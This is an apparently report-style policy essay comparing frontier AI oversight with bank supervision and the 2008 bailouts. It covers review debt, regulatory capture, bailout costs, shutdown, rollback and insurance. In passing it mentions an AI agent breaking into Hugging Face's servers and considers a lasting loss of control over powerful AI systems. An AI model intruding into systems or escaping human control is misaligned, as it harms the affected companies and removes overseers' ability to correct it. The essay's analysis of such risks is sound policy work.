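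Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract, which they say is how American bank supervision began. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, a private association of banks, examined members when rumours spread about them and could suspend or expel those that failed. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind, so the powers to stop would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company could withdraw over a decision worth years of work, so they expect that governments will eventually need to pass laws. Their plan also has no place to station a supervisor once a developer has published a model for anyone to run. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in seeing the plan adopted.

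Until then, they ask each laboratory to publish two numbers for every generation of its systems: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. If a system takes six months to build and eight to check, the laboratory will start the next one before it has resolved all the questions about the last. They call this backlog "review debt." A long review can still be a bad one, so the numbers can warn of a problem but cannot establish that a system is safe.

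The two proposals would work better together. Mehta's coordinator could see several laboratories at once but, in the trial he proposes, would have no legal power over them. The resident supervisor could stop a dangerous run but might not know that a rival laboratory had recently had the same problem. The supervisor could also use Mehta's metrics to decide when to intervene, which Rosenbacke and colleagues leave largely to a rulebook that does not yet exist.

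An earlier proposal, *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, dealt with coordination between countries. It called for "technoprudentialism", a name taken from macro-prudential policy. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would coordinate national authorities when AI threatened to disrupt the world. A scientific panel would establish the facts, and separate talks, similar to arms control, would keep the United States and China from an all-out race. Technology companies would take part because they control much of what governments want to regulate. The proposal barely covers how to measure a laboratory's risk, a gap Mehta tries to fill. But a coordinator in one country could not slow a competitor in another, whereas an international board would at least give governments somewhere to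 negotiate.

### False assurance

Mehta himself raises the most serious objection, which is that his metrics are estimates built on other estimates. Ratios and tiers can make them look like bank capital without the conditions that make bank capital work. Hacker and colleagues report that some critics make a similar complaint about the AI Act, calling its duties "risk theatre". Rosenbacke and colleagues expect markets to treat any published answers as a sign that the problem is under control.

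Mehta replies that he is copying the purpose of the Basel rules rather than their form, and that a trial would test the metrics before anyone relied on them. The trial would stage incidents, such as an insider trying to steal data through a company's agent, and measure how quickly people responded and how long the intruder remained. This could show whether the reporting system works, but it could hardly show whether 5 × 10²⁵ is the right place for the strictest tier, because that depends on how often systems above it cause disasters, and there are too few cases to estimate that. For a long time, officials should treat the metrics as a reason to examine a laboratory more closely, and should never stop examining one because it scores well.

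### Capture and the advantage to large companies

Regulators may come to serve the firms they oversee, as the OTS did with Washington Mutual. Mehta proposes making officials wait before taking jobs at laboratories, requiring them to disclose private meetings with the laboratories, and hiring enough experts to check companies' claims. Hiring experts is the most useful of these remedies and probably the hardest to achieve, because few people understand AI systems and the laboratories pay them very well. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that many capable supervisors will have worked for a laboratory or hope to. They think good rules can reduce this dependence and make it easier to see, but cannot remove it.

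An alternative to one powerful regulator is competition among private ones. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI developers. Mehta thinks his coordinator could use these regulators' reports. The experience of rating agencies suggests that they may win business by being lenient. The government would have to check their results and revoke licences, which requires the same expertise that officials lacked in the first place.

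Expensive rules can also protect the companies that can afford them from competition. Mehta would match requirements to a lab's capability, give start-ups a supervised space to experiment in, and provide free compliance tools. California's revenue threshold has a similar effect. These measures largely address the problem for small firms. They do less for a company just behind the leaders, which would face the full cost as soon as it became a serious competitor.

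### What a government might do with the data

Unlike most people who compare AI with banking, Mehta asks what a hostile government could do with a supervisor's powers. A coordinator with detailed reports on every laboratory could use them to spy on new capabilities, make companies cooperate with intelligence agencies, demand hidden access to their systems or punish those out of political favour. A later government could also make a voluntary reporting system compulsory. Governments already want things from AI companies besides safety, as Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon showed.

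He would limit by law what officials may do with the data, keep model parameters and commercial secrets out of the reports, let courts review major decisions, and add a board that includes laboratories and civil society. The law would also expire unless legislators renewed it. These protections are sensible, but some weaken the defences against the companies. A coordinator that never sees a laboratory's internal details must trust others to check the laboratory's ECAR score, and giving laboratories seats on the board invites regulatory capture. The need for renewal also gives lobbyists regular chances to end the law, probably in a quiet period, when the danger is easiest to forget.

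## Bailouts, recovery and what AI lacks

Limits on an AI system's tools and network access can make a disaster less likely, but they cannot undo one. When prevention failed in banking in 2008, governments could still lend, guarantee debts and take over failing firms. People who use the crisis as a warning about AI argue that no comparable rescue would be possible after an AI disaster. Whether they are right depends on what the 2008 rescue repaired and on the kind of harm the AI causes.

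### What the rescuers did

A bank might own mortgages worth $100 if it holds them until the borrowers repay, and owe $95 to lenders who can demand their money back at any time. If they all do so at once, the bank has to sell the mortgages immediately, and frightened buyers may offer only $85. The bank then fails, although with more time it could have repaid everyone. A central bank can prevent this by lending it the $95 and holding the mortgages as security until the borrowers repay. The Federal Reserve's lending of this kind peaked above $1 trillion in December 2008, according to *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

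A loan does not save the bank if its mortgages really are worth only $85, because it then owes more than it owns. Such a bank needs new capital, so the Treasury bought shares in banks across the country. The FDIC also guaranteed new bonds that banks issued and removed the limit on its insurance for the accounts that businesses use to pay staff and suppliers. The Treasury promised that shares in money market funds, which savers treat much like bank accounts, would keep their value of $1. A guarantee that everyone believes may cost nothing, because nobody then has a reason to withdraw their money.

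The government took control of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and AIG. Early in 2009 the Federal Reserve tested whether the 19 largest bank groups had enough capital to survive another shock, a test that many experts credit with helping to restore confidence. By late 2012 most of these measures had made more money than they lost.

| Measure | Size | Result by late 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | Over $1 trillion at its peak | About $19.7 billion of interest and fees, and no losses on the programmes that had closed |
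| FDIC guarantees | $346 billion of bank debt and $835 billion of deposits at their peaks | Over $11 billion of fees, against expected losses of about $2.4 billion |
| Treasury guarantee of money market funds | Over $3 trillion | $1.2 billion of fees and no losses |
| Treasury purchases of bank shares | $205 billion | Almost $220 billion received |
| Help for AIG | Up to $182 billion | A gain of about $23 billion |
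| Help for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $187 billion | $50 billion of dividends, with the final result unknown |

### What the rescue cost

Figures like these led many people to conclude that the rescue was free. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2024) put the cost of the $700 billion rescue fund at only $31 billion. Most of that came from helping homeowners avoid foreclosure and from aid to AIG and carmakers, according to CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2020), which also found that the fund made a profit on its other dealings with financial firms. CBO counts AIG as a loss because it includes only the fund's own money, whereas most of the gain in the table came from the Federal Reserve's part of the rescue.

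Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*, argues that adding up the cash afterwards is the wrong way to measure a bailout's cost. Suppose the government pays $100 for shares in a failing bank. There is a 70 percent chance that the economy recovers and the shares sell for $120, and a 30 percent chance that they sell for only $20. On average the government will get back $90, so it has given away $10 on the day of the rescue. If the economy recovers, newspapers will report a $20 profit, but taxpayers still ran a 30 percent risk of losing $80 at a time when many of them were already out of work.

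Lucas estimates the direct cost of the American bailouts at $498 billion, valuing each measure at roughly the time officials took it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac account for $311 billion of this, the rescue fund for $90 billion, and the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer whose losses attracted little attention, for $60 billion. The results vary enormously with the method. According to a conference summary by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Lucas's figures for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac range from a cost of $311 billion at the time of the rescue to a cash gain of $58 billion. Pricing the government's guarantee before anyone expected a crisis gives a cost of $8 billion. Her preferred figure of $311 billion is the best guide to whether the decision was good, because officials in 2008 could not know that a recovery would come.

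### What nobody got back

Even Lucas's $498 billion figure for the bailouts is small beside the damage to the economy. American output fell by nearly 5 percent between December 2007 and June 2009 and did not regain its old level until the third quarter of 2011. Economists measure the loss as the gap between actual output and the path it would have followed without the crisis. Nobody can observe that path, and estimates vary widely. GAO cites a CBO estimate of $5.7 trillion by 2018, more than eleven times Lucas's figure, and says the loss could exceed $10 trillion if output never caught up with that path.

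A decade after the crisis, output had not returned to its old path. *The Financial Crisis at 10* (Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein, 2018), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, concluded that it was unlikely to do so. The paper estimated the loss at about $70,000 of lifetime income for every American, or nearly $23 trillion for a population of about 325 million. Such estimates can't cleanly separate the effects of the crisis from everything else that affected the economy, a limitation GAO notes in the studies it reviewed.

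The unemployment rate reached about 10 percent in October 2009 and stayed above 8 percent for more than three years. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession often never make up their lost earnings. GAO cites a study that found people who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession still earned 20 percent less than similar workers 15 to 20 years later. People who lose their jobs are also more likely to report depression, strokes and heart attacks. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, says nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes because of the 2008 crisis.

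The contrast between a reversible banking crisis and an irreversible AI disaster needs some care, because many of the losses of 2008 were permanent for the people who suffered them. The Federal Reserve got its money back, but unemployed people could not recover the years they spent out of work. The country did keep its capacity to produce, make laws and compensate people, though it often did not compensate them.

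### Why money could repair so much

The main shortage in the panic was of money that lenders were willing to lend, and a central bank can create money. The houses behind the mortgages were still standing, and the offices and factories still worked. Much of the loss was a matter of who would be paid less than they expected, and governments and courts can decide that. They can wipe out shareholders, as the American rescues mostly did, turn debts into shares, or spread the cost over future taxpayers. When the FDIC's insurance fund runs short, for example, the law requires the FDIC to charge the surviving banks.

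The American government was also outside the failing system. Investors fleeing mortgage securities bought its bonds, so it could borrow cheaply when banks could hardly borrow at all. Smaller countries did not always have this advantage. In September 2008 Ireland's government guaranteed almost everything its big banks owed. The losses were too large for the country to cover, and in 2010 it had to borrow from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. A rescuer must be able to absorb the damage and must not depend on the firms that are failing.

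A crisis response also needs institutions that already exist. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London think tank Chatham House, attributes part of the success of the 2008 response to agencies and laws that were already in place. GAO cites experts who criticized the decision to save Bear Stearns but not Lehman, a criticism the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission shared. It also cites the view that supporting house prices may have slowed the recovery. Even so, many experts agree that the measures probably prevented a more severe crisis in the short run.

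### Which AI harms could be repaired

Some AI accidents would be easier to repair than a banking crisis. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face in 2026, the company can rebuild them and change its passwords. A developer can withdraw a faulty model, and courts can order the developer to compensate people the model wrongly refused loans. Theft of files is harder to repair, because the owner cannot erase what the thief has learned from them.

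The AI failure most like a bank panic would be a simultaneous failure of the main AI providers. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how this could stop the services that depend on them, including banking, healthcare and food distribution. As in a panic, most of the harm would come from suddenly losing something everybody relied on, and it would end when the service returned. But no public body can create computing capacity within hours. A government could prepare by reserving some capacity and requiring hospitals and banks to practise working without their usual AI systems.

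Stolen model parameters are a more lasting problem. Once others have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards. Defenders can still fix the software flaws that the model would exploit, so the harm can be contained, though it is hard to reverse.

No payment can bring back people killed in a mass-casualty disaster, such as an epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI. Society might still recover, since governments, courts and markets survived COVID-19, which killed millions. But a sufficiently deadly pathogen might not leave enough of these institutions to organise a recovery.

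A lasting loss of control over powerful AI systems would remove the conditions that made the 2008 rescue possible. New money would not help, and there would be no debts to renegotiate. The rescuers might also be caught up in the failure, because the army, the power companies and the cyber-defence agencies might by then depend on the same systems. The claim that AI has no bailout is therefore strongest for the events that are least like any past accident and whose probability is hardest to estimate. It is weaker for ordinary failures, where most of the usual means of repair still exist.

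### Shutdown, rollback and insurance

The closest equivalent to closing a bank in an emergency is shutting down a model. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to invest in shutdown procedures, automatic cut-offs and ways to distribute urgent fixes. They also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in a crisis, and conditions agreed in advance that trigger a response. The FDIC often closes a small bank on a Friday and reopens it under a new owner on Monday, so customers barely notice. Nobody has arranged anything similar for hospitals that rely on a model that has to go offline, and the more people depend on a model, the more reluctant officials will be to stop it. A shutdown also works only on computers that the developer or a cooperative cloud company controls.

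Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a system. It works well if the fault is new and somebody notices it quickly. But replacing today's model with last month's does not undo the emails, code or payments the newer model has already sent, and the older model may have the same hidden fault.

Insurance can cover harms that money can repair. It can also make a disaster less likely if insurers inspect the companies they cover and charge careless ones more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from an insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, but the company did not fund the research.

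Compulsory insurance is supposed to correct the problem that a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners' share of it is only $50 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the cost to society, but the owners would lose money on it. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Buying that much cover at a fair price would raise the developer's expected yearly cost from the risk by $20 million, to $70 million, which is still far less than the cost of the safeguard.

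Insurance can at least get help to people faster. Under American nuclear law, private insurers have staff ready to provide immediate financial relief after an accident. But insurers need some idea of how likely a disaster is, and Trout accepts that they have little data on accidents at AI companies.

### Whether firms without a rescuer take more care

Some economists would expect AI companies to be safer without the prospect of a bailout. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed in *Too Many to Fail* (2007) how the prospect of a rescue can encourage banks to fail together. If one bank fails, a healthy rival can buy it and the government can let its owners lose everything, but if many fail, there are too few buyers and the government has to step in.

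Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If they lend to unrelated industries, both fail 1 percent of the time. If they lend to the same industry, either both fail or neither does. Choosing the same industry raises each bank's chance of a rescue from 1 to 10 percent, but removes its 9 percent chance of surviving alone and buying its rival cheaply. The banks will copy each other if a rescue is worth more to them than that bargain.

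Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole found a similar effect in bank borrowing in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). A central bank will not cut interest rates for a whole economy to save one bank that relied on overnight loans, but it may do so if most banks relied on them. Each bank that borrows this way therefore makes it safer for the others to do the same. GAO reports that experts generally agree the 2008 measures may have increased moral hazard by leading firms to expect help next time.

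AI developers can't expect anyone to reverse a catastrophe, so they have less reason to gamble and no reason to gamble together. This argument has some force, and it fits models of racing in which firms slow down once the danger to themselves is large enough. The history of banking supports it only partly. Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, American banks funded far more of their assets with owners' money than modern banks do, as one would expect if they knew no one would rescue them, but they still had panics. GAO's list of American banking crises since the Civil War includes those of 1873, 1893 and 1907.

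The lack of a rescuer does not make a company more cautious if it does not believe in the danger. Suppose three developers put the chance that their next system will cause a disaster at 1, 2 and 3 percent, and the true figure is 2. Their average estimate is correct, but the developer with the 1 percent estimate has the least reason to wait. Trout calls this a version of the winner's curse, in which a bidder wins an auction by overvaluing the prize. He adds that founders of technology start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic and fond of risk.

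Even well-intentioned companies face this problem when each decides alone. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead also gains little by holding back, because it would suffer from a disaster no matter who caused it.

AI companies may also expect help for themselves. Trout thinks governments increasingly see the industry as vital to the economy and national security, so after a disaster they might support the company responsible with loans, contracts or emergency services that it does not fully pay for. This would combine the moral hazard of banking with harm to victims that no bailout could reverse. Trout notes that public anger might instead lead to a harsh crackdown, in which case companies should expect less help.

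Bailouts also made banks less cautious, mainly through their effect on lenders. Lucas finds that the biggest direct beneficiaries in 2008 were unsecured lenders, and that most shareholders lost nearly everything. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to watch a bank or charge it more for being reckless. The future victims of an AI system are mostly strangers to the company, so they can't charge it more for taking risks.

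### What smaller failures taught

If the worst failures allow no recovery, people have to learn from smaller ones. Finance did this poorly after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998. The fund had borrowed about $25 for each dollar of its own and bet that unusual gaps between the prices of similar investments would close. After Russia defaulted that August, the gaps widened in many markets at once, and the fund lost about $4.6 billion in less than four months. It had borrowed heavily, hidden its derivatives positions and relied on models that treated related bets as independent, and the same problems brought down much larger firms ten years later.

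The rescue by other banks worked smoothly. Lehman contributed to it, and Bear Stearns refused to. Taxpayers lost nothing, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn. A smooth rescue can persuade people that the system is sturdy. Regulators recommended in 1999 that hedge funds disclose more, but Congress did not require it and passed its derivatives exemption the next year.

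Officials were better prepared for the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the FDIC took over the bank the next morning. Officials already had ways of keeping a failed bank open while they looked for a buyer, and the bank's shareholders lost their money. Paech uses the case to argue that emergency plans should be designed before the emergency. Part of the response was still improvised, because officials decided over a weekend, under an emergency exception, to protect all deposits, although most were above the $250,000 insurance limit. Wealthy depositors elsewhere may now expect the same. The preparation also did not prevent the failure, since the bank's supervisors had left many of their warnings unresolved.

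The American nuclear industry learned more from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Since 1975 the law had required plant owners to share the cost of a very large accident, but they would pay only afterwards, and Trout notes that they did not set up an effective body to police one another. After Three Mile Island they realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and its grades now affect what owners pay their joint insurer. The accident was dramatic enough to frighten the public and damage the industry's profits. A government regulator that could revoke licences also backed the institute.

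AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout says it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute. The break-ins of 2026 prompted companies to pause some work and invite evaluators in, a stronger response than the one to Long-Term Capital Management's near-collapse. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the chance for reform after a crisis passes quickly as attention moves on. They think a serious AI crisis might be the only thing that gets countries to cooperate, and they want treaties drafted in advance. That is sensible, but the plan works only if governments survive the crisis.

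### If AI companies cannot pay their debts

An AI company could also cause a crisis by running out of money, a danger familiar from bank rescues. Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, cites analysts who expect $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in five years. Estimates of the yearly revenue needed to justify the investment range from $650 billion to $2 trillion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $17 billion in 2025. Their sales have since grown very fast, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's alone were running above $65 billion a year.

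Ramzanali worries about circular financing. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer. He also points to borrowing through separate legal entities and to private loans that pension funds and insurers ultimately finance.

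A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint argues that a repeat of 2008 is unlikely. Many investors already fear an AI bust, whereas few doubted house prices in 2006. Most of the lenders have also committed their money for longer periods, so they can't all demand it back at once. The column still finds the financing opaque. For example, if Nvidia had to honour its guarantees on the future value of its chips, it would be paying out just as falling chip prices hurt its profits.

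The usual tools would work here. A central bank could lend to banks caught in the panic, and bankruptcy courts could pass data centres to new owners. Ramzanali would have the government turn abandoned data centres into a public computing service. He opposes a bailout of AI firms, though he says some companies have begun to suggest one. If a government did help, he would want the public to get something in return, such as shares. Guarantees would be tempting because they look cheap, but Lucas (2024), in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?*, finds that governments still underreport what guarantees cost.

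A financial crash could still affect safety. Ramzanali expects companies short of money to cut research, which would slow the growth of AI capability but could also shrink the teams that test and secure the systems. A bankrupt developer's most valuable asset might be the parameters of a dangerous model. A bankruptcy court normally tries to get creditors the best price, and the highest bidder might not be the safest owner.
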